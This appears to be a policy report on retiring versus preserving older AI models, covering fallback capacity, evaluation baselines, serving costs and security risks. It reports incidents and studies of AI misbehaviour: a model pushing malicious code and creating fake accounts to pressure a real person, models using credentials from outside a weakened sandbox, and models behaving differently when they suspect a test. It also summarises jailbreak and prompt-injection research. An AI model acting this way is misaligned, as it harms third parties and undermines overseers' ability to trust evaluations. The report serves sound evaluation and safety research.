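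A rival developer's model works best as a fallback when few other customers need it at once. Suppose a developer that handles 30% of the world's AI requests withdraws its current models, and the other developers can each handle 10% more requests than usual. Together they can absorb another 7% of the world's requests, less than a quarter of those displaced. An older version from the original developer avoids this shortage because it can run on the chips the withdrawn models were using.

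## Older versions as a baseline for comparison

To find out whether a new model is safer than the last one, a developer has to give both the same test, using the older version as a baseline. The older version doesn't need to catch the newer model's mistakes or take over its work, and it can be a good baseline even if it is too dangerous for customers to use.

Evaluators often describe new models in relative terms. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 safety report that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. UK AISI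 needed results from the older models to find this mixed pattern.

### Why stored scores are not enough

A developer can rely on an old model's recorded scores only while the test stays the same. Tests of AI models change often, so the developer may need to run the old model again.

Suppose an old model scored 80% on 1,000 programming problems, and the developer later finds that the grading software rejected correct answers to 50 of them. The developer can regrade the answers if it saved them, but it has to run the old model again if it saved only the score or needs to reword the problems. Entire benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also go out of use. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for withdrawing all or part of a benchmark. Once researchers replace a benchmark, the old scores can't be compared with the new ones.

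The material a model works on can change too. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for bugs in Firefox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, according to a Mozilla engineer, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results, although each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mythos 5.2 therefore had the harder job, and its advantage is probably larger than the results suggest. Mozilla could measure that advantage by running both models on the same copy of the code.

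Stored scores don't help with a behaviour that nobody had thought to test. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had gone far beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it.

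UK AISI then wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports the results for eight models. The last column shows the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
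|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

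If UK AISI had been able to run only the newest model from each company, it would have learned that Opus 5.5 never attacked and GPT-6 Astra often did. Results from the older models show that attacks peaked with Mythos 5 among the Claude models and increased from one GPT model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

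### The sandbox comparison

Anthropic made a similar comparison in November 2026. It deliberately weakened the barriers of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems, and then put models in it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords, keys or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Without Mythos 5, a reader would see two similar low numbers and might conclude that the test was too easy or that Claude models had never had this problem. Mythos 5's 39% rules out both. The drop from 39% to about 3% is also too large to be chance, since even 100 scenarios per model would be enough to separate the two rates. But if the scenarios were independent, Anthropic would need about 62,000 of them per model to be reasonably sure that the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% was real.

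The comparison can't show why the rate fell. Newer Claude models more often suspect that they are being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues have the same problem with the fall from 60% to almost nothing, so they can't say with confidence that the later models are better behaved. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave properly) in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

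Suppose Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise left as often as Mythos 5. For suspicion alone to explain the drop from 39% to 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in roughly 92% of scenarios.

Anthropic has published a related figure from a different set of tests, in which its investigators examined the model's internal activity and scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If the sandbox scenarios had aroused suspicion in 43% of cases, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%, so something else would have to explain the rest of the drop. But an unlocked sandbox may look more like a test than the other scenarios did.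 cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but says almost nothing about how much it changes behaviour.

One remedy is to make the scenarios more realistic until the newer models no longer recognise them as tests. The old 39% would no longer apply, so Anthropic would have to run Mythos 5 again on the new scenarios. As models get better at recognising tests, evaluators will have to rewrite them more often, and scores from before and after each rewrite won't be comparable.

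### Finding differences between versions

Repeating a test works when researchers already know what to look for. They can also replay a particular incident with several models. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the record of the July attack up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the summary to add evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let each model continue from there in a simulation with no internet access.

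Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even after 16 such edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They also asked the models whether continuing would harm a real person. All seven models in this experiment except Opus 5.5, including Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, often attacked in situations where they had answered that it would. This kind of inquiry requires the model that caused the incident, which its developer may have retired by the time anyone notices the harm.

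A broader method is to send two versions thousands of ordinary requests and search the answers for consistent differences. People or another AI model can suggest a pattern, such as "the new version agrees with the user more often", and then check it on fresh requests. A search like this might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. But the answers will also differ in many harmless ways, such as length and layout, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

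Researchers can also compare what happens inside two versions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can't directly compare these lists between separately trained models, because the same idea can correspond to different numbers in each. A tool called a crosscoder learns a shared set of patterns from both models' numbers as they process the same text. A pattern active in only one model may be a sign of something new, but the tool can wrongly label a shared pattern as unique to one model, and researchers still have to show that the pattern affects behaviour. This method requires the weights of both versions, so for closed models only the developer, or someone it trusts with access, can use it.

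### Earlier models as a safety standard

Comparing a model with an older version shows whether a risk has grown, but the older version may not have been safe. A model that attacked in 30% of UK AISI's runs would look much better than Mythos 5 and much worse than Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8's 8% failure rate may also make it look better than it is. It often reached its text limit before finishing, and when it held back, it was usually because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome those obstacles. An old model's low failure rate can therefore reflect limited ability more than good training, so evaluators need to read its reasoning as well as count its failures.

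The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one of its own earlier releases. If the new model scores no higher on benchmarks relevant to a particular risk, and the developer knows of no other difference likely to increase that risk materially, the developer can treat the new model as similarly safe and doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. This will rarely help with a flagship model, which normally scores higher than its predecessor, but it could help with smaller releases. A developer that can still run its reference model can also add better benchmarks to the comparison later.

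### Research that outlasts the model

When a developer retires a model, outside researchers lose more than the developer does, because they have no copy of the weights. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, a study of predicting medical outcomes from limited data, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. OpenAI will retire that version of GPT-4o about a year after the researchers used it. After that, other scientists won't be able to repeat the GPT-4o half of the study through OpenAI's ordinary service. They will still be able to repeat the Llama half, for which the researchers recorded the software version and the type of chip.

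Sometimes a model changes before a study is finished. During *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Google's model moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers kept their instructions the same, but identical instructions don't make two models equivalent. In other studies, the exact version is unknown. *Large language models for late-life depression* used consumer apps that displayed a name such as "GPT-5.5 Instant" but no exact version. Even a complete archive of older models would not help anyone repeat that work, because nobody would know which one to use.

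Universities can add to the problem by making updates convenient. Duke OIT offers staff and students the model name "duke-current", which always points to a recent model, according to *Action required update Duke AI Gateway models upcoming retirements*. This saves work for someone running a chatbot, but a researcher who uses the name needs to record which model it points to on each day of the study.

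Haggstrom points out in *On model weight preservation* that retiring models also removes them from studies of how fast AI is improving. *AI model history is being lost* adds that nobody can predict what form AI will take, so researchers need to be able to go back and test older models.

In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Nature Communications, 2024), Johnson and Obradovich accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting outdated models, but ask developers and policymakers to find ways to retire models that still allow research across versions. According to *AI model history is being lost*, their suggestions include that developers should not be penalized for keeping outdated models accessible, and that they could deploy a model on request. Deployment on request suits comparison particularly well, because the old model occupies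 chips only while someone is studying it.

### What a usable archive contains

Anthropic has promised to preserve model weights, but weights alone are not enough for a faithful rerun. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that results from models anyone can download may also depend on the tokenizer, configuration, software, hardware and sampling settings. A developer rerunning a commercial model needs several items beyond these.

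| What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | It turns text into the numbers the model reads; with the wrong one, the model receives gibberish |
| Configuration | It specifies how the weights fit together |
| Inference software and hardware details | Newer software may not load the model, or may round its calculations differently |
| System prompt and message format | The developer's standing instructions can change behaviour as much as an update does |
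| Sampling settings | They control how much chance enters the choice of each word and how long the model reasons |
| Safety filters | They block or redirect requests before or after the model handles them |
| Tests, with the model's original answers | They let engineers check that the restored model behaves as it used to |

Whether safety filters should be on or off depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a test of finding 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards for this test. With them on, the score would partly have measured how many requests the filters blocked. But researchers studying what customers experienced would need the filters exactly as they were at the time.

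A restored model can work properly without repeating its old answers word for word. Many models choose words partly at random, and even when they don't, small rounding differences can change an answer. If a model originally got 72% of 1,000 questions right, a restored copy that gets 71% is probably working properly, but one that gets 60% probably has the wrong instructions or a missing component.

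None of this requires a public service, which may not be enough anyway, since UK AISI ran its models without their cybersecurity filters and read their full reasoning. A comment on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* argues that running an old model once a month would take negligible computing power, although it would take more work if its software was hard to install. A developer could load an old version for a few days when it releases a new model, rewrites an important test or discovers a new behaviour, and give access only to its own staff and approved researchers. Each run would also test the archive, so engineers would notice a missing file before they needed the model as a fallback.

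## The cost of keeping a version running

Loading an old model for an occasional test is cheap, but a version that customers can use at any moment needs hardware reserved at all times. That hardware costs the same however few people use the version, so the cost per request rises as users leave.

### Why little-used models are expensive

A developer normally runs at least two copies of a model so that one failure doesn't stop the service. Suppose each copy of an old version uses eight accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that run AI models, at $3 an hour each. Two copies then cost 16 × $3 × 8,760 hours, or about $420,000 a year, not counting engineering work.

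The $3 is a round figure. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) cites a price listing that gives the October 2026 rent of an Nvidia H200 accelerator as $4.59 an hour, or $2.29 for "spot" capacity, which the owner can take back at short notice. The two copies would cost about $640,000 at the first price and $320,000 at the second.

If the developer needs two copies in each of three regions, to give fast answers or keep customers' data in the right country, the bill rises to $1.26 million at $3 an hour. The table shows the cost per request for a single region.

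| Requests per day | Hardware cost per request |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $0.001 |
| 100,000 | $0.01 |
| 10,000 | $0.12 |
| 1,000 | $1.15 |
| 100 | $11.52 |

Popular models are cheap per request largely because of batching. An accelerator must read the model's weights to produce each word, and one reading can serve many users at once. Requests to different models can't share a batch because they need different weights. If a copy could serve 50 people at once but has only one user, that user's request accounts for almost the whole cost of every reading.

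*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured wasted GPU capacity at Alibaba's model-hosting service. Of 779 models, the least used 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. By these figures, a GPU reserved for the popular models handled about 16 times as many requests as one reserved for the rest. Many of the little-used models were probably specialised rather than old versions, but an old version with few users ties up GPUs in the same way.

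A developer can charge more for an old version. On Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, some ageing models enter a period of "extended access" before shutdown. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* tells customers to expect higher prices, set by the model's developer, during this period. The blog Barking Iguana lists extended-access prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of $6 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $30 per million output tokens. These are twice the ordinary prices that the website Atonement Licensing gives for the model's second version. At double the price, the hardware can pay for itself with half the traffic, but an old model can lose far more than half.

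### Does the cost grow linearly?

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow "roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves. It repeated the point about cost in its 2026 update on Claude Opus 3. Anthropic did not give the cost of one more version in either statement, and linear growth alone doesn't show whether that cost is small or large.

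The minimum number of copies grows linearly with the number of versions kept. In the example above, ten old versions in three regions would need 480 accelerators and cost $12.6 million a year. A developer with 100,000 accelerators would set aside about 0.5% of them.

When a customer uses an old version instead of the new one, the developer's total work in answering requests may hardly change. Tessera and Janus, who oppose retiring models, argue in *On Deprecations* (2025) that computing costs adjust to demand and that most of the expense lies in software and complexity. They are right about a version that is still busy, but one that gets a hundred requests a day still needs a minimum number of copies running, unless the developer accepts slower service.

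The spare capacity needed for busy moments grows more slowly than the number of versions. Suppose a service has 100 requests in progress on average, and they arrive independently. The standard deviation is then about 10, so a developer that wants a margin of two standard deviations needs room for 120 requests. If the same traffic is split evenly among ten versions, each needs room for about 16.3, or 163 in total. The total margin rises from 20 to 63, a factor of roughly the square root of ten.

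Maintenance work can grow more slowly or more quickly than the number of versions. Ten versions with the same architecture can share most of their serving software, but ten with different architectures may each need their own code. If ten versions must each work with 20 product features, engineers have 200 combinations to test and maintain, and every new feature adds ten more. When a developer adds both versions and features, this work grows faster than the number of versions.

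Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable for a conventional service that always keeps every version ready, but much weaker for an old version that customers are willing to wait for.

When accelerators are scarce, their rental price understates the cost of keeping an old version running. Suppose a developer has more customers for its newest model than it can serve, and each accelerator running that model earns $10 an hour after other expenses. The 16 accelerators holding the old version then cost about $1.4 million a year in lost earnings, minus whatever the old version earns. If the developer later has accelerators to spare, the old version becomes much cheaper to keep.

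### Loading a model on request

A developer can keep an old version on a server's disk and load it only when someone asks for it. The first user then has to wait for it to load, a delay called a "cold start". *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with over 400 billion. A model that was already loaded began answering in less than a second.

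The reason for the wait depends on the model's size. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* that loading the weights took only 5% to 11% of the wait for models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. The server spent most of the rest preparing the software, including compiling the model into code for its chips. In Yuan's test of a model with 235 billion weights, loading took 162 of 236 seconds. That test reused previously compiled code, which accounts for part of the difference.

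Both groups shortened the wait. Kim's group let the first server to start a model share its preparation with the others, and completed other steps before anyone had chosen a model. This cut cold starts from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds, although the experiment used only two servers and a simulated pool of shared memory. Yuan's group ran start-up steps at the same time and read the weights in larger blocks. On its faster machines, this made cold starts 3.2 to 7.2 times as fast as with standard software. A similar improvement would cut a five-minute wait to about 40 to 95 seconds.

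The weights also need to be stored close to the accelerators for a model to start quickly. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that FlashServe started models up to 49 times as fast as loading them from Amazon's remote storage did, but only 3.3 times as fast as ServerlessLLM, which keeps weights on the server itself.

Loading an old version only when someone requests it can save most of the hardware cost. Suppose each use occupies one eight-accelerator copy for 20 minutes, including five minutes of loading. That costs $8, so ten uses a day cost about $29,000 a year, compared with $420,000 for two permanent copies. This assumes that the accelerators do other useful work the rest of the time and that some are free when a user arrives. A version loaded this way could also serve as a fallback in an outage that would otherwise last days, since a few minutes of loading would matter little.

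### Sharing accelerators among models

Several models can also take turns on the same accelerators. Older systems typically let a model finish its current request before switching to another, which works badly if answers take a long time. Xiang and colleagues give a formula for the average number of models that are busy at any moment:

busy models = M(1 − e^(−λT))

Here M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests each receives per second, and T is the number of seconds a request takes. At Alibaba's average of one request per model every 27 seconds, and about 17 seconds per request, nearly half the models were busy at once. A system that switched only between requests could therefore fit fewer than three models on each GPU. For old versions that each receive one request every ten minutes, the formula gives fewer than three busy models out of a hundred, so they would be very well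 suited to sharing GPUs.

Alibaba's system, Aegaeon, can switch models in the middle of an answer. This works because a model can write text faster than the user needs to receive it. In one of Xiang's examples, three models share a GPU, and each produces a token every 25 milliseconds, though its user needs one only every 100. Each model runs for three seconds and produces 120 tokens, enough to last its user 12 seconds. The three turns take nine seconds and the switches take another three, so each model starts again just as its user's text runs out.

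In a trial on Alibaba's commercial service, Aegaeon cut the number of GPUs needed for 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. The researchers saw no breach of the service's speed targets in 70 hours of monitoring. In separate tests, switching models took less than a second for those with 7 billion to 13 billion weights, whereas an unoptimised start-up could take 26.9 seconds. Aegaeon's normal target was to begin an answer within ten seconds. But when the researchers tightened this to two seconds and required faster text generation, Aegaeon did no better than a system that kept its models permanently loaded.

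*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness. A system that keeps swapping two models can spend more time moving weights than answering if both receive requests at the same time. Prism keeps some models loaded together, shifts spare memory to whichever is busy, and unloads idle ones. It can reload a model from the server's ordinary memory in 0.7 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the model's size. Two companies tested Prism by sending identical requests to clusters with and without it. With Prism, one produced 3.89 times as much text per GPU, and the other earned 2.86 times as much revenue per GPU.

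These results are strong evidence that sharing works for small and medium-sized models, but the largest models are harder to share. Switching to the 500-gigabyte model from the report's opening example, divided among eight accelerators, would take at least two seconds each time at the 32 gigabytes per second that Xiang and colleagues assume for each connection. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory, like those in their tests, could hold at most four such models. Aegaeon also saves time by reusing one set of serving software for all its models, so an old version that needs its own software would benefit less.

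### Batches and scheduled sessions

A developer can save more if users don't need an immediate answer. In a batch-only service, the developer collects requests during the day and runs them together. If one copy handles three requests a second, loading the model and answering 10,000 requests takes about an hour. That costs $24 a day, or about a quarter of a cent per request, compared with 12 cents when two copies run all day. For research, the developer could instead run the model only in announced sessions, such as eight hours on the first Monday of each month.

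| Service | Illustrative hardware cost per year | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies always loaded | $420,000 | None |
| Shared accelerators, with Alibaba's 82% saving | $75,000 | About a second per switch for small models, longer for large ones |
| Loading on request, ten uses a day | $29,000 | About five minutes for a very large model |
| One batch a day | $9,000 | Up to a day |
| One eight-hour session a month | $2,300 | Up to a month |

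A bank that uses an old version to check live payments needs one of the first two services, while a laboratory repeating last year's safety test could use any of them. Supporting comparisons like the laboratory's is therefore much cheaper than supporting live checks.

### Upkeep

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for users, lists maintenance overhead and limited capacity as reasons for retiring models. An unchanged model still needs maintenance because the systems around it change. New accelerators may need different low-level code or handle number formats differently. The developer's apps may start to send images or tool instructions in a form the old version can't read. Engineers then have to maintain a translation layer or a separate branch of the serving software, and test the old version whenever they change code it shares with newer models.

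The software used to run language models can change quickly enough to make recent work out of date. Kim and colleagues describe WarmServe, a system that saves time by preparing software processes in advance. Its designers built it on version 0.6.3 of vLLM, a widely used program of this kind. By version 0.20, vLLM had added a long compilation step by default and moved its core into a separate process, and WarmServe's preparation covers neither.

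A developer can limit this work by freezing the old version in a container, a package that includes the model's software and most of what the software needs. Engineers can then leave it alone until the developer replaces the accelerators or someone finds a security flaw. To handle either event, the developer needs written instructions and at least one current employee who has followed them before.

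Upkeep becomes the main expense once the developer has reduced the hardware bill. If an old version takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, its upkeep costs $125,000 a year. That is less than a third of the cost of two permanent copies, but more than 50 times the cost of monthly sessions. Much of this work would carry over to other versions with the same architecture, so a second version might need far less of the engineer's time.

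### What storage costs

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, one copy of the 500-gigabyte model costs $120 a year, and three copies in different places cost $360. Keeping two copies loaded all the time costs more than a thousand times as much.

Secure storage costs more than disk space alone, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer needs to encrypt the weights, strictly control who can read them, and regularly check that they are intact. It already needs to do this for its current models, so protecting one more set of weights should add little to the cost. Even if security made storage a hundred times as expensive, the three copies would cost $36,000 a year, less than a tenth of the hardware bill for keeping the model running.

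Archiving also lets a developer put off upkeep until it needs the model, if it ever does. If two engineers at the same $500,000 a year each took three months to get an archived version working on new accelerators, the job would cost $250,000, as much as two years of continuous upkeep. A three-month delay might be acceptable for a historical study but would be far too long for a fallback.

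## The risks of running an unsupported model

Keeping an old version running takes hardware and engineers' time, and the version can also do harm while people use it. Software companies have faced this problem for decades. After a company stops supporting a product, attackers keep finding security holes in it that nobody fixes.

### What happens to unsupported software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls a device unsupported once its manufacturer stops monitoring it for defects and releasing fixes. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a joint fact sheet with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers equipment such as firewalls and routers, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. Hackers working for governments break into unsupported devices and use them to reach the modern, supported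 systems behind them.

In 2025 attackers exploited flaws in Cisco firewalls, including one that let them run their own code on the device. CISA ordered federal agencies to find all their firewalls of the affected types, check them for break-ins, upgrade those they meant to keep and disconnect any that were past the end of support. An agency that had kept an unsupported firewall as a spare therefore had to disconnect it at a time when it might have needed a spare.

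In 2026, CISA made replacing unsupported edge devices a standing rule for US federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, the rule gave civilian agencies three months to list their unsupported devices, a year to replace those already past their deadlines, and 18 months to deal with the rest.

Like an old firewall, an old AI model keeps its weaknesses until someone addresses them. It can also give attackers a way into more valuable systems. If a company lets an old model read incoming email and use the payment system, a stranger who tricks the model with an email can reach the payment system, even if that system is modern.

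A model differs from a firewall in three ways. A firewall's owner can leave it running for years without the manufacturer's help, whereas the developer of a closed model runs it on its own machines and can monitor it or switch it off. Engineers can often trace a firewall's flaw to particular lines of code, while a model's vulnerability to manipulative prompts is spread across billions of weights. Support also guarantees less security for a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems and states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every one.

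### How an unchanged model becomes riskier

Attackers learn more about a model the longer it stays in use. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a contest in which 464 people tried to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages, usually without the user noticing. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of new attacks. They had an easier job than most real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But if attackers can keep finding new attacks at a steady rate, they will have more to use each year the model stays in service, because the old ones keep working too.

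Developers can train a new model to resist attacks discovered after the old one was finished, but the old model's refusals stay the same. A way of disguising harmful requests that nobody had thought of in 2024 may be well known by 2026, and the old model was not trained to refuse requests disguised that way.

An old model's knowledge also goes out of date. It may recommend a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, or tell a programmer to use a software component with a security hole that researchers found last month. The developer can let the model search the web for newer information, but attackers hide instructions in some web pages, and an old model may be poor at resisting them.

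Staff who understood the model move to other projects or leave. When a customer reports odd behaviour, somebody has to work out whether it is a new attack, a change in the surrounding software or something the model has always done. CISA defines a device as unsupported partly because nobody monitors it for defects. A model can also go unmonitored while it still answers every request normally.

### Are newer versions harder to attack?

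Older models are usually easier to attack than newer ones, but not always. Most of the tests measure jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. *JailMeter* (2026) compared successive Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often against newer ones, especially within a family. *SoK* (2026) compared models released from 2023 to 2025 and also found the latest ones clearly more robust. Even the two most robust, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed against about 17% of attacks on average.

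Protection against jailbreaks can improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. At that rate, a model kept in service for two extra years could fall far behind, although the institute also found that protection varies between models.

A test of recent Claude models goes against the trend. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attacks to try to get help with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful. The table covers the two kinds of attack used on all three models.

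| Model, oldest first | Successful attacks | Where it was relatively weak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | Technical requests, such as those about malicious software |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.72% | Misinformation |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | Psychological manipulation, white-collar crime, violence |

The newest model did worst, but Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by the time Fable 5.1 came out, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. With about 15,600 attempts per model, chance can't plausibly explain the differences.

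The developer can matter as much as the model's age. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that safety improved within model families from one generation to the next, but that the families kept the same ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to break four current models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. A well-defended model from last year could therefore be harder to break than a rival's newest model.

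### Attacks that work on several versions

Tests of hidden instructions suggest that moving users to an older model will often fail to protect them from an attack that controls the newest one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. GPT-5 was the most resistant model, and attacks that succeeded against it worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model.

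*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same imbalance in an earlier contest. It also found that related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have similar weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues collected 95 attacks that worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models they tested.

An attack on a strong new model is therefore likely to work on its weaker predecessor, while many attacks on the predecessor won't work on the new model. This makes the old version a poor hedge, because it adds weaknesses and gives little protection against attacks that work on the new one. Jailbreaks may not follow this pattern as closely. In Franco's tests, the three Claude models' weak points barely overlapped, so moving users from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 might stop an attack that relied on psychological manipulation, but it could also let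 through one aimed at getting malicious software.

### Why patching is difficult

A developer could retrain an old model to resist new attacks, but the result would be a different model. Customers would have to test it again, and researchers would lose the original as a baseline unless the developer also kept its weights. Retraining can also introduce new faults, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did. A developer that keeps improving an old version ends up running a second line of new models, each tested less than those in its main line.

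Filters avoid this problem because they sit outside the model, so a developer can update them without changing its weights. A filter built for this year's model can often protect last year's too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, notes that companies that host their own models usually add such layers of defence.

Franco's results suggest how much blocking requests can help. In one kind of attack, Fable 5 responded to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. When the models did respond, the attacks succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage here came from not answering. A developer could give an old model some of the same protection by blocking requests with an external filter, but this would also turn away more legitimate requests.

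Filters work best when a single message is clearly dangerous. They are less suited to a fault that builds up over a long conversation, such as agreeing a little too readily with a troubled user every day for months. No single reply may look bad enough to block. A strict filter can also remove what users wanted from the old model, even though its weights haven't changed.

### Older models can usually do less damage

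An attacker who breaks an old model gets a less capable assistant than a newer one would be. The models that the UK AI Security Institute tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In its tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

An old model's lower ability doesn't always make up for its weaker defences. Suppose attackers can break an old model every time and a new one in one attempt out of ten. If the old model then completes 10% of harmful tasks and the new one 50%, a hundred attempts produce ten completed tasks with the old model and five with the new one. For the most serious attacks, though, the old model may be unable to succeed even when it complies fully. Anthropic relies on a similar difference in ability when it uses Opus 4.8 for flagged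 cybersecurity requests, even though Opus 4.8 was more compliant with such requests than the Fable models in Franco's tests.

A model's age is a poor guide to its ability when developers replace models every few months. Mythos 5, for example, already has two successors, but it attacked real people during a test in July 2026 and could still cause harm.

Some harms also require little ability. An agent with access to confidential emails can do damage by forwarding them to a stranger, and a 2024 model can do this as well as a 2026 one. Giving bad personal advice doesn't take much ability either. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her stop taking her medicine before her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim.

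### The case of GPT-4o

The longest public dispute over an old model concerns how GPT-4o harmed and helped its ordinary users, and has little to do with attackers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it as ChatGPT's default, and most users lose access |
| Within days | OpenAI restores it as an option for paying users after protests |
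| September 2025 | ChatGPT begins moving some sensitive conversations to other models |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and university customers lose it in their custom chatbots |
| 23 October 2026 | Date set for shutting down the earliest API version |
| 14 January 2027 | Date set for shutting down the two remaining dated versions |

The protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours of the August withdrawal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show the views of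 committed protesters rather than those of most users.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the final removal of GPT-4o, it said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. By January 2026, OpenAI had given users more control over the personality of newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

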